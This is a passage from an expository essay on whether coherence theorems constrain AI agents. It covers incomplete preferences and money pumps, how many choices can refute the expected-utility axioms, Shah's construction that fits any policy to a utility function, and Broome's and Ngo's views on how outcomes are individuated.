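An observer learns nothing from the first offer. In the third, an agent that takes the album cannot value it and the egg equally, unless it made a mistake or doesn't care about dollars. An agent that takes the egg with the dollar might belong in any of the three columns, so the observer may have to repeat the offer many times.

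The test doesn't work on the totally indifferent agent, because an extra dollar is no improvement for it. An agent that cannot compare any two things would also take either item in every row. The test can distinguish indifference from an inability to compare only if the agent prefers some things to others. We would have to ask the monk whether he judges all things equal or makes no judgement at all.

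### Whether gaps are costly

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from a claim common among AI safety researchers, that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to make dominated choices if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated choice is worse than an available alternative in some respect that the agent cares about and better in none. In 2023 Thornley argued that no such theorems exist. The VNM theorem isn't about dominated choices. The complete class theorem, which researchers also cited, is about them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The remaining arguments are money pumps, and Thornley thinks that an agent with gaps can escape the money pump for completeness.

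Suppose the woman with the gap starts with the egg and a dollar. She can swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap gives her anything she ranks below what she is holding, so she may accept both and end up a dollar down. But her preferences don't force her to accept both. Thornley proposes a policy of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this policy, if she has swapped the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses to swap the album for the egg alone.

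This policy would be a poor defence if it made her act against her own preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. Taking C would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. In that case C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than A, and would not have turned A down.

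Shah disputed Thornley's framing, saying that all theorems have assumptions. He offered a small coherence theorem of his own about an agent that can name a price for any swap between two states of the world. If the agent never loses money on a series of swaps that returns it to its starting state, its strict preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replied that avoiding cycles is much weaker than maximising expected utility. Shah also acknowledged that an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences. By the end, they disagreed mainly about what counts as a "coherence theorem".

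A more serious reply uses chance, and the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued along these lines in 2023. Suppose a coin toss will give the woman either the plain egg or the plain album. She can then swap the egg for the album and a dollar, or the album for the egg and a dollar, depending on which she gets. She cannot rank the two sides of either swap, so she may refuse both. Thornley's policy allows this because she never keeps anything worse than what she turns down. But refusing both swaps gives her a half chance of the egg and a half chance of the album, while accepting both gives her the same chances and a certain dollar.

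She can avoid losing the dollar by committing before the toss to accept whichever swap comes up. Someone indifferent between the egg and the album would do the same, so her choices are now compatible with the VNM axioms. This doesn't show that she has VNM preferences, because she may still have no answer if asked the next day whether she prefers the egg with a dollar to the album. The reply gives an agent with gaps in her preferences a good reason to plan ahead, but a much weaker reason to fill the gaps.

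Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with the critics and treat the possibility as useful for design. They suggest building AI tools whose preferences are coherent within a task but are not represented by any single utility function.

### Axioms that exclude total indifference

Many theories of choice include an axiom that rules out the indifferent agent. Savage's postulate P5, from 1954, requires that the agent strictly prefer some act f to some act g (f ≻ g). For Savage, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leads to a dry walk if it rains and a needless burden if it doesn't. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe P5 as "simply a non-triviality requirement". Elliott finds the same condition in Ramsey's theory and in that of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who required that some proposition be good and its denial bad.

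These theories need the condition because they derive an agent's probabilities from her preferences. The economist Robert Aumann and the statistician Frank Anscombe published a method in 1963 that shows how the derivation depends on it. To find out how likely someone thinks rain is, the method uses two prizes, x and y, of which she prefers x. She chooses between a bet that gives her x if it rains and y if it doesn't, and a lottery that gives her x with a known probability π and y otherwise. MIT's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* explains that her probability of rain is the π at which she is indifferent between the two. If that happens at π = 0.3, she thinks rain is 30% likely.

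If she is indifferent between x and y, every π from 0 to 1 passes the test, so the probability is undetermined, like the monk's 0/0. Anscombe and Aumann's non-triviality axiom requires at least one strict preference. With this axiom, the theorem yields a non-constant utility function and exactly one probability distribution, as *Anscombe-Aumann subjective expected utility model* sets out.

The indifferent agent satisfies Savage's other postulates, some of them because they never apply to it. P4 applies only when the agent prefers one outcome to another, P6 only when it prefers one act to another, and P3 only to events that are not null. Roughly, an event is null if the agent never cares what an act would lead to if the event happened. An ordinary agent who treats rain this way presumably thinks that rain is impossible. For the indifferent agent, both rain and no rain are null, and no probability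 distribution can assign zero to both.

Economists who study purchases have a different reason to exclude total indifference: their theory would otherwise rule nothing out. Dziewulski and colleagues describe the condition these economists typically add, local non-satiation, which requires that for any basket of goods, some basket arbitrarily close to it is better. The condition still allows the consumer to dislike some goods.

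Two shopping trips show what the condition rules out. On Monday apples cost £2 and loaves £1, and a shopper buys two apples and one loaf for £5. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys one apple and two loaves, again for £5. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for £4. Under local non-satiation, some basket close to Tuesday's is better than Tuesday's, and she could have afforded it on Monday. She chose Monday's basket instead, so she must like it strictly more than Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, she must also like Tuesday's strictly more than Monday's, which is impossible.

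Afriat's theorem extends this test to any finite number of purchases, and Hal Varian later gave it the form that economists now use. A record passes if it contains no cycle like the shopper's. Any record that passes also fits a continuous utility function on which more of any good is always better and extra units never become more valuable as they accumulate. So local non-satiation has the same testable consequences as the much stronger assumption that the shopper has a utility function of this kind.

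Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need a non-triviality axiom. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains, their theory takes the probabilities as given. The theorem therefore only has to find a utility function, and a constant function qualifies. Requiring L ≻ M for at least one pair of lotteries would simplify the theorem slightly, because with finitely many outcomes every agent would then strictly prefer a best outcome to a worst one, and these two would fix the ends of the utility scale. The requirement would exclude only the indifferent agent, and constant functions are a tiny minority of utility functions.

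The extra axiom would rule out almost no record of observed choices. If none of the options on a record could have led to some outcome, we can assign that outcome a utility of 1 and every other outcome 0. This utility function is not constant, but every recorded choice is still optimal. An agent might have such preferences. If it cares only about whether Caesar crossed the Rubicon, it strictly prefers some outcomes to others, but it cannot affect whether he did, so it chooses exactly as the indifferent agent does. Local non-satiation constrains choices more because it requires every basket, including those the shopper can afford, to have a strictly preferred basket close to it.

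## The agent that acts only once

Drexler's third agent can have strong preferences and act on them, but it makes exactly one choice, so Drexler concludes that it "cannot exhibit inconsistent preferences". The woman who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can make two choices between pairs without revealing the inconsistency, so one such choice won't reveal it. Offering her all three options at once doesn't reveal it either. She prefers another option to whichever one she takes, but a utility function that ranks the one she takes highest will fit her choice.

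A constant utility function fits any record of choices. To rule it out, Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, interpret each choice as a strict preference for the chosen option over the rejected one. A long enough record can then conflict with the axioms, and the length needed depends on the axiom.

### How many choices expose a violation

Forced choices can never show that an agent violates completeness, because an agent that cannot compare A with B still has to take one of them. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) shows that what a finite record can refute depends on what the observer can record. If the observer can record only "she ranks x at least as high as y", completeness can never be refuted, since a missing record for a pair is no evidence that she fails to rank it. Refuting it takes an observer who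 can also record "she does not rank x at least as high as y", and who does so for the same pair in both directions. An agent can provide that evidence by describing her preferences, but not by choosing one of two options.

Showing a violation of transitivity takes three choices: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Two choices can show that someone reversed a preference, by taking A over B today and B over A tomorrow, but that involves no third option. The three choices must also be among the same three options. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, point out that if every question uses two new options, some complete and transitive ranking fits the answers, however many there are.

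Testing independence requires two choices, and the Allais pair is the standard example. The table lists the hundred tickets in each lottery and shows the safer option minus the riskier one.

| | Nothing | $2,400 | $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| First question, riskier | 1 | 66 | 33 |
| Difference | −1 | +34 | −33 |
| Second question, safer | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| Second question, riskier | 67 | 0 | 33 |
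| Difference | −1 | +34 | −33 |

In both questions, the agent can give up 33 tickets that each carry a $2,500 prize, plus one blank ticket, and get 34 tickets that each carry a $2,400 prize. Either answer is unremarkable alone, but no single utility function can account for making the swap in the first question and refusing it in the second.

The two choices don't contradict the independence axiom as it is usually written. Lim and Strzalecki observe that a computer program checking the axiom against the record would find nothing to check, because neither question is a mixture of the other with something else. They are linked by a third question that nobody asked, a choice between a sure $2,400 and a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500. Giving both options in that question a 34% weight and adding a 66% chance of $2,400 produces the first Allais question, while adding a 66% chance of nothing produces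 the second. If she would take the sure money in the third question, her second choice violates independence, and if she would take the gamble, her first choice does.

It is still unclear whether she is making a mistake. Segal (2023) argues that independence can remain appealing even though people violate it in experiments, and that they may have other concerns, such as fear of deep remorse if the gamble pays nothing. If that remorse belongs in the description of the outcome, the two questions no longer offer the same swap.

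Continuity says that a suitable probability *exists*, and claims of existence are hard to refute. Chambers and colleagues recall the philosopher Karl Popper's example, "there is a non-white swan", which no number of white swans disproves. Suppose a man would refuse any chance of death, however small, for $10. He violates continuity. We watch him refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance, then one in a million. Let u be 0 if nothing changes and 1 if he gains $10. Refusing a chance p of death requires

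u(death) < −(1 − p)/p,

which for one in a million means a utility below −999,999. Any finite list of refusals includes a smallest p, so a low enough number fits them all, and he looks like an ordinary maximiser who is very afraid of dying.

Mononen (2024), in *The Empirical Content of Expected Utility*, proves the general result that, given completeness, transitivity and a strong form of independence, continuity adds nothing that choices could refute. With the weaker forms of independence in common use, it does add refutable content. Economists often call continuity a merely technical axiom, but whether they are right depends on which form of independence they assume.

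### One test for any record

A condition that the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published in 1975 covers all of these cases. For each choice, it takes each outcome's probability under the chosen lottery minus its probability under the refused one. As Lim and Strzalecki restate Fishburn's theorem, some utility function fits the record of choices if and only if no weighted average of these differences across choices is zero for every outcome.

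An average of zero rules out a utility function. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two Allais questions counts. If the agent gets what she chose in that question, she has a 33.5% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $2,400 and a 16.5% chance of $2,500. If she gets what she refused, her chances are the same. Since she strictly prefers what she chose in both questions, a utility function for her would have to give this lottery a higher expected utility than itself, which is impossible. The same argument applies to the woman with the circular preferences. If a die picks one of her three pairs, what she takes and what she refuses both give an equal chance of A, B and C.

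The other half of the theorem can be shown geometrically, with each difference drawn as an arrow from a common point. If no weighted average of the arrows is zero, some direction makes an angle of less than ninety degrees with every arrow, and its coordinates serve as the utilities.

A computer can run this test quickly by using a linear program to look for the utility function. Lim and Strzalecki also give an equivalent axiom, a strengthened form of independence, which guarantees that such a function exists. Checking the axiom directly is harder, because it means going through the choices in every order and with each pair both ways round. Ten choices have about 3.7 billion such arrangements.

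### A single choice that fits no utility function

Fishburn's test also shows that Drexler's claim about the single-action agent needs a qualification. Suppose the menu contains A, B, and a fair coin toss between them, M, and the agent chooses M as strictly the best of the three. The expected utility of M is halfway between u(A) and u(B), so it cannot exceed both, and no utility function fits even this single choice.

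Basu and Echenique explain that an agent who takes x from a menu of x, y and z reveals that it prefers x to y and x to z, but not how it ranks y against z. One choice from a menu of ten therefore gives nine comparisons. The same option wins all of them, so a single choice can never reveal circular preferences, but it can conflict with independence.

On a more lenient reading, the agent may be indifferent between its choice and some other options, but not between all the options on the menu. A choice is optimal under some utility function that is not constant on the menu exactly when it lies outside the relative interior of the menu's convex hull. The convex hull is the set of all lotteries one can make by mixing the options, and its relative interior is the hull without its edge. For a finite menu, the relative interior consists of the mixtures that give every option some weight.

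To prove one direction, suppose the choice is a mixture that gives weight to every option. Its expected utility is then an average of the options' expected utilities. If any option were worse than the choice, another would have to be better, and the choice would not be optimal. So all the options must have the same expected utility. For the other direction, suppose the choice lies on the edge of the hull. Some line (or, with more outcomes, a plane) then touches the hull at that point, with the rest of the hull on one side. Utilities that increase towards this line make the choice optimal without making all the options equal.

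Suppose the traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam can pick any of the three trips for certain, or a single lottery.

- If the lottery is a coin toss between Cardiff and Bangkok, it lies on the edge. Utilities of 1 for Cardiff, 1 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam make it optimal, though tied with two of the trips.
- If the lottery gives each city a one-third chance, it lies in the interior, and only a traveller who doesn't care where she goes could rank it at the top.
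- Any sure trip is a corner of the hull, so it can be uniquely optimal.

Drexler's claim therefore holds for every menu of sure outcomes, since each sure outcome is a corner, and for every choice between two different lotteries. But exceptions are not rare. If someone draws four lotteries over three outcomes uniformly at random, there is a one-in-three chance that one of them falls inside the triangle formed by the other three.

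People sometimes want a mixture for its own sake. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. A defender of expected utility will say that "she got it by a fair toss" and "she got it because I chose her" are different outcomes, so the coin toss is not a mixture of the other two options. That reply seems reasonable in the parent's case, though it needs a limit, such as Gustafsson's principle about when two outcomes count as different.

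### How many patterns of choice fit

For longer records, the important number is how many outcomes the lotteries share. Suppose each question offers two lotteries over the same n outcomes. A utility function fits the record if the lottery taken always has a higher expected utility than the lottery refused. Each choice gives a difference vector, which is the probabilities in the lottery taken minus those in the lottery refused. If these vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, then some utility function makes every difference in expected utility exactly 1 and so fits the record. The entries of each vector sum to zero, so at most n − 1 of the vectors can be independent. Up to n − 1 choices with independent difference vectors therefore fit some utility function, whichever lotteries the agent takes.

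The Allais pair has three outcomes and only two choices, which is within this limit. People's choices can still violate the axioms because the difference between the two lotteries is the same in both choices, so the two differences are not independent.

Beyond n − 1 choices, some patterns of answers fit no utility function. With three outcomes, we can set one utility to zero and plot the other two as a point on a plane. Each question corresponds to a line through the origin, which separates the utility functions that rank one lottery higher from those that rank the other higher. Ten questions give ten lines, which cut the plane into 20 wedges, and each wedge corresponds to one pattern of answers. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, so 1,004 fit no utility function.

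The general count for m questions is

2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n−2)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things from a. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the underlying theorem to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, and its three-dimensional case to Jakob Steiner in 1826. It assumes that the differences are in general position, meaning that any n − 1 of them are linearly independent.

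Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one question at a time. Each new question splits in two the existing regions that its boundary crosses. The boundary is a space with one dimension fewer, and the earlier questions divide it into pieces, one for each region it crosses. So the new count of regions is the old count plus the count for the earlier questions in one dimension fewer. On the plane, each new line through the origin splits two wedges, which adds two to the total.

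The table shows the share of answer patterns that fit some utility function.

| Outcomes | 2 choices | 4 choices | 10 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 2% | 0.004% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The share of patterns that fit is always one half at 2(n − 1) choices. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, found this while studying an early kind of learning machine that classifies inputs by their weighted sum. The weights correspond to utilities. Cover also showed that with many weights the share drops abruptly, so that nearly all patterns fit just below 2(n − 1) choices and almost none fit just above.

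A related result concerns whether an agent's past choices settle its answer to a new question. With three outcomes, the new question's line passes through two of the existing wedges, and an agent whose utilities lie in either of those could answer either way. After ten choices there are twenty wedges, so the answer is open in only a tenth of them, but after one choice there are only two wedges, so the answer is open in both. We therefore learn little from the single-action agent's compatibility with the axioms, because fitting a utility function to its one choice doesn't let us predict any other, except when another question offers the same swap.

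The axioms allow the most answer patterns when the questions are in general position. An experimenter can detect violations much more easily by repeating the same swap against different backgrounds, as Allais did. If all ten questions offer the same swap, in the same or different amounts, only two of the 1,024 patterns satisfy the axioms: always making the swap and always refusing it.

Basu and Echenique study the reverse problem, in which the observer knows how much each outcome is worth to the agent but not how likely the agent thinks each state of the world is. In their example, Bob, a journal editor, suspects that Alice is testing her own theory with questions chosen so that no set of answers could refute it. Bob wants to know the largest number of questions for which Alice could do this, which statisticians call the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. Basu and Echenique report that, for expected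 utility, it equals the number of states.

By analogy with n outcomes, one would expect the number of states minus one, and the simplest case suggests that their figure is one too high. Suppose the only states are rain and no rain, so the only unknown is how likely the agent thinks rain is. For each question, there is at most one threshold at which the answer changes. Two thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into at most three parts, so two questions cannot produce all four patterns of answers, and Alice's trick works with only one question. In both settings, one dimension is lost because probabilities sum to one.

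This doesn't affect their main finding that expected utility is much easier to refute than its rivals. With ten states, eleven questions are enough to satisfy Bob. Choquet expected utility, which allows an agent's degrees of belief not to add up, needs more than 250 questions with ten states and more than 180,000 with twenty. For max–min expected utility, in which the agent judges each option by the worst of several probability distributions, no number of questions is enough once there are three states. It is therefore fair to call the axioms trivial to satisfy over a few choices, but not over many choices with the same outcomes.

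An agent can act thousands of times and still be as unconstrained as one that acts once, as long as it never meets the same outcome twice. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes for each question at random from a continuous range, the record fits expected utility with probability one, whatever the subjects answer. This is because each question has new prizes, whose utilities no earlier choice has fixed. The largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, choices13k, uses this design, and Lim and Strzalecki found no violations among its 4,741 subjects with at least two questions. When they also required that more money be better, 2,035 of the subjects had faced questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of these violated the stricter theory.

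### Choosing a whole life at once

How many choices an agent makes also depends on what counts as a choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage considered a person who makes a single decision about how to live and then carries it out. The modern equivalent is choosing a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action for every history it might face. An agent that picks a policy at the start and always follows it acts only once in this sense, so Drexler's example would cover every agent.

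But an agent that merges many choices into one must choose among all the combinations of their options. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 plans, even if the agent learns nothing along the way, so picking one involves 1,023 comparisons. With that many options, it is much more likely that some are mixtures of others.

The Allais questions show what happens. Suppose that a coin toss will decide which of the two the agent faces, and that it must commit to a plan beforehand. It has four plans:

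| Plan | Nothing | $2,400 | $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option in both | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Riskier option in both | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Safer in the first, riskier in the second | 33.5% | 50% | 16.5% |
| Riskier in the first, safer in the second | 33.5% | 50% | 16.5% |

The third plan is the common Allais pattern. It lies exactly halfway between the first two, consistent plans, so the menu is again A, B and a coin toss between them. An agent that picks the Allais plan as better than both consistent plans fits no utility function, even though it has acted only once.

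Circular preferences can also show up in a single choice. Suppose a die will pick one of the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, and the agent chooses a plan that says which item to take from each pair. There are eight plans. Six follow a ranking, and each gives its top item a two-thirds chance and its second item a one-third chance. Drawn on a triangle, these six form the corners of a hexagon. The two circular plans give every item a one-third chance, which puts them at the centre. Treating a life as one act therefore moves the inconsistency from the sequence of choices to the choice of plan, where the test for a single choice can detect it.

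An observer may still miss the inconsistency, because the coin lands one way and the agent answers only one question. To find it, we need to know the agent's whole policy, including the answer it would have given if the coin had landed the other way.

Savage did not think that anyone could choose a whole life in this way. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that he contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap", which can always be followed in a small world, with "Cross that bridge when you come to it", which is sometimes necessary in a large one. Savage built his theory for small worlds, and called treating every world as small "ridiculous" and "preposterous". In a large world the agent makes its choices one by one, with no original decision behind them, so the number of its acts is again the number of times it chooses.

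### One function, many calls

Drexler's fixed predictive functions raise the same question of counting. He is right that a single call that returns one of two options cannot violate the VNM conditions, for the same reason as with any agent that acts once. A single call that picks from a longer menu can violate them if it picks a mixture of options over the options themselves.

A fixed function can make circular choices across calls, like the one connected to a trading account. A list of ten items contains 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, functions that return one item from each pair. Only 10!, or about 3.6 million, of them follow a ranking, which is roughly one in ten million. A fixed function gives the same answer to the same input, but "A or B" and "B or A" are different inputs. A function that always returns the first option will choose A from one and B from the other.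 Researchers run this kind of consistency test on language models.

One could reply that each call is a separate agent. Drexler lists continuous existence among the assumptions people carry over from biology, and notes that an AI system can instead start up on demand. Suppose a service starts a fresh copy for every request and deletes it afterwards. Every copy is then a single-action agent, but the preferences of the function they share may still be circular. The axioms don't determine whether the copy or the function is the agent. A customer who pays a penny for each recommended swap loses the same amount either way.

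Even when the choosers are separate people, observers can test them as a group. Suppose that a thousand people each answer one of the two Allais questions, chosen by a coin toss, and that each maximises expected utility with their own utility function. Both questions offer the same swap, so the same share of people should accept it in each, apart from chance differences between the groups and people who are exactly indifferent. Lim and Strzalecki derive a similar rule for three questions. If 80% of people take A over B, and 80% take B over C, then at least 60% must take A over C. A population with the woman's circular preferences would fail this test completely, even though each person chose only once.

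Real groups fail such tests too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people an 80% chance of 4 or a sure 3, and only 20% took the gamble. When both chances were divided by four, making the options a 20% chance of 4 or a 25% chance of 3, 65% chose the chance of 4. No mixture of people who each maximise expected utility without error would produce both figures.

Random slips complicate the comparison because they will affect the second question more. For someone who values the prizes at face value, the first gamble is better than its alternative by 0.2 and the second by only 0.05. Lim and Strzalecki propose replacing the first gamble with a 75% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4, which makes the advantage 0.05 in both questions. People who are equally prone to slips should then split the same way on both. The $2,400 version of the Allais questions already has this property,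 because the difference between the two options is the same in each question. A gap between the groups would show that some of these people do not maximise expected utility, even allowing for slips. But each person's single answer would still fit a utility function, so nobody could identify the people who do not.

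## How any behaviour can be given a utility function

An agent that acts once usually fits some utility function because its one choice has nothing to conflict with. In 2018 Rohin Shah showed how to write a utility function for an agent that acts any number of times. His recipe starts from the agent's whole policy. For each history h and action a, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes a after h, and 0 otherwise,

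and add up the results over all the steps. The agent scores 1 at every step, and nothing can score more.

The recipe works even for someone who throws money away. Suppose a woman owns an apple. On Monday a trader offers to swap it for a pear if she pays a penny. On Tuesday he offers to swap whichever fruit she holds for the other one, again for a penny. She accepts every offer.

| Monday | Tuesday | She ends with | Shah's utility |
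|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Swap | Apple, minus 2p | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Swap | Keep | Pear, minus 1p | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Keep | Swap | Pear, minus 1p | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Keep | Keep | Apple | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The total counts how often she does what her policy prescribes. Paying twopence to get her own apple back therefore has the highest total, and keeping the apple and the money has the lowest. An agent that ranked all lotteries over these four histories by their expected totals would satisfy every VNM axiom.

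Shah's further claim that any other policy scores less is nearly right, but a policy that differs only in situations that never arise scores the same. For example, a woman who would keep the apple on Tuesday if she had kept it on Monday still swaps twice and scores 2. The recipe also assumes that the policy never chooses at random. If the policy tosses a coin between two actions, we can give both of them a 1, but then always taking the first action scores just as well as tossing the coin.

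### When an episode can end early

Shah's post cites an earlier paper for the construction, and one of that paper's authors pointed out a problem in the comments. Suppose a cleaning robot has a ten-minute shift. Its policy is to switch itself off in the first minute, but to sweep in any later minute if it is still running. Switching off scores 1 and ends the episode. If the robot sweeps in the first minute, it scores 0 for that minute and then 1 for each of the other nine. Staying on therefore has a total utility of 9 under Shah's function, compared with 1 for switching off, so the robot's policy is not optimal.

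The commenter's fix gives the agent 0 at every step after it departs from the policy. Switching off still scores 1, but sweeping now scores 0 for the whole shift. Shah accepted the correction, explaining that he had assumed an agent that never stops. The original version is like the machine that locked its door to gain more motionless minutes, and the corrected version is like the machine that valued only never having acted.

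The earlier paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), proposed using a user's feedback to learn what they want, then training an agent to maximise the resulting reward. It used the construction to argue that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. Leike and colleagues argue that if the agent gets a reward every few steps exactly when its history so far belongs to H, an optimal agent will keep to H with certainty.

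Their stated condition, that H is not empty, is slightly too weak. The argument needs some policy that stays in H whatever the world does, and no policy could guarantee that if H contained only histories in which a certain coin lands heads. Leike and colleagues also list questions that the existence of a reward function leaves open, such as whether a model can learn it from a reasonable amount of data. They welcome the result that some reward function fits any behaviour the user could want. Shah concludes instead that if a suitable function exists for every behaviour, we learn nothing about what a particular agent does from the fact that one exists for it.

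### Maurice and the mountains

Philosophers had reached the same result by describing options more finely. The best-known example comes from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, examines it at length. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. That looks like a cycle. But Maurice explains that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down the mountains, and not if he had turned down Rome. He therefore has four options in mind, and he ranks them without any cycle:

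home (having turned down Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (having turned down the mountains).

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all of his choices. The economist Amartya Sen gave the gentler example of a dinner guest who takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. It would be odd to call the guest irrational.

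But if Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes, anyone may split every option according to what else was on offer. Three options then become six outcomes, each of which appears in only one of the three pairwise choices. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to whatever she refused will fit any set of answers. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. It also arose in the experiments with randomly drawn prizes. It explains why Shah's recipe works, since an agent never faces the same history twice.

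James Dreier gives the most general version of this argument in "Rational Preference" (1996), an essay that Shah later recommended as a fuller treatment of his own argument. Suppose someone takes X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X. The Y she refused and the Y she took were available at different times and against different alternatives, so we need not treat them as the same option. Dreier concludes that nobody's behaviour could reveal a cycle of preferences. He also thinks "maximise expected utility" is empty advice, because someone who violates the axioms has no utility function to maximise and someone who obeys them is already maximising one.

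### Broome's limit on dividing outcomes

Broome used the emptiness problem against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), a chapter first published in 1993, distinguishes extreme Humeans from moderate ones. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some patterns of preference, such as cycles, are irrational. Broome argues that the moderate view reduces to the extreme one, because no pattern counts as a cycle if people may divide outcomes as they please.

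Broome offers two ways to stop the collapse. The first, his principle of individuation, treats outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson added the same rule to the money pump. The second, his requirement of indifference, lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but requires a rational person to be indifferent between two outcomes if the difference gives her no reason to prefer either. Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational on their own, which no Humean can accept.

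The two rules agree in Maurice's case. If looking like a coward is no reason to prefer one way of staying at home to another, the principle of individuation treats the two as the same option, and his preferences are cyclic again. He also violates the requirement of indifference, because he should rank the two equally but puts one at the top of his list and the other at the bottom. If looking like a coward is a good reason, his preferences satisfy both rules. The verdict therefore depends on a judgement about cowardice, which transitivity can't settle.

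This seems a reasonable standard for people. The woman with the apple can hardly defend losing twopence by saying that she values histories in which she follows her policy. But Broome's rules concern what it is *rational* to care about, and a machine might care about something else. If an engineer built a robot that valued trading in circles, it would keep doing so even if we called it irrational. The rules therefore don't help much in predicting what an agent will do.

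Dreier found them too strict even for people. He would let Maurice keep his preferences if he really cares which alternative he turned down. To test this, Dreier asks Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home after turning down Rome. Nobody can offer Maurice that choice, because if he stayed at home he would be turning down mountaineering, not Rome. But he can think about it, and if he prefers staying at home, his cycle was only apparent. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or doesn't care what the alternative was, his preferences are irrational.

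Mamou tests this proposal on two more travellers. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She likes Rome better than mountaineering, but going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home whatever the alternative was, so she fails Dreier's test, though she seems as reasonable as Maurice. Alanis has Mauricette's reasons but happens to give the answer Dreier wants, so she passes for a reason that has nothing to do with her choices.

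Mauricette is a good counterexample. Dreier could reply by testing every comparison, including those that can never arise, but there are many comparisons to test. Three options give six finer outcomes and 15 pairs, of which only three can occur as real choices. Ten options give 4,005 pairs, of which 45 can occur. Alanis is less of a problem, because her preferences are consistent and the axioms don't require people to be consistent for the right reasons.

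### States of the world instead of histories

The other way to restore content is to fix in advance what counts as an outcome. In a reply to Shah, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared treating outcomes as states, meaning snapshots of the world at one moment, with treating them as whole histories. Ngo imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about states, she has paid $150 to end up where she started, but she may just like round trips if she cares about histories.

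A small example shows how much this decision matters. Suppose travel is free, and each day the agent can stay where it is or go to either of the other two cities. A policy that depends only on the current city assigns a destination to each of the three cities, so there are 3³ = 27 such policies. The table shows how many of them are optimal from every starting city.

| Utility depends on | Optimal for some utility function | Optimal for some non-constant one | Uniquely optimal for some |
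|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| The city where it spends each night | 27 | 21 | 3 |

If one city is best, the agent should go there from everywhere, which gives three uniquely optimal policies, one for each city. If two cities tie for best, it may go to either. The remaining six policies send the agent to a different city from each starting point, and they are optimal only for an agent that values all three cities equally. Under two of them the agent travels in a circle, and under another it stays where it starts. So when outcomes are states and moving carries no penalty, even a null agent is hard to describe as wanting something, if we know it would also have stayed put in the other cities.

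Ngo nevertheless argues against defining preferences over states, because this excludes sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether she had succeeded, since the records may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. The goals of Drexler's AI services also depend on more than the state at one moment, because the services must finish within a limited time and budget.

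Ngo also thinks that the definition excludes too little. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so she never returns to exactly the same state. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later, the second offer leads to a different state, in which she has an ice cream and remembers refusing one. An observer must decide which of these differences to ignore, which is Broome's problem again. If the agent is also uncertain about the world, the observer can rationalise almost any choice by attributing strange enough beliefs to the agent.

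Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and speak instead of goal-directedness, a term that is at least openly vague. His case that no theorem requires preferences over states is convincing. The worry about sunburn matters less in practice, since economists ignore the date on a loaf of bread without much trouble. But the axioms don't imply that the agent ignores such details too, so that has to be a separate assumption about its preferences.

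### What the agent would have done

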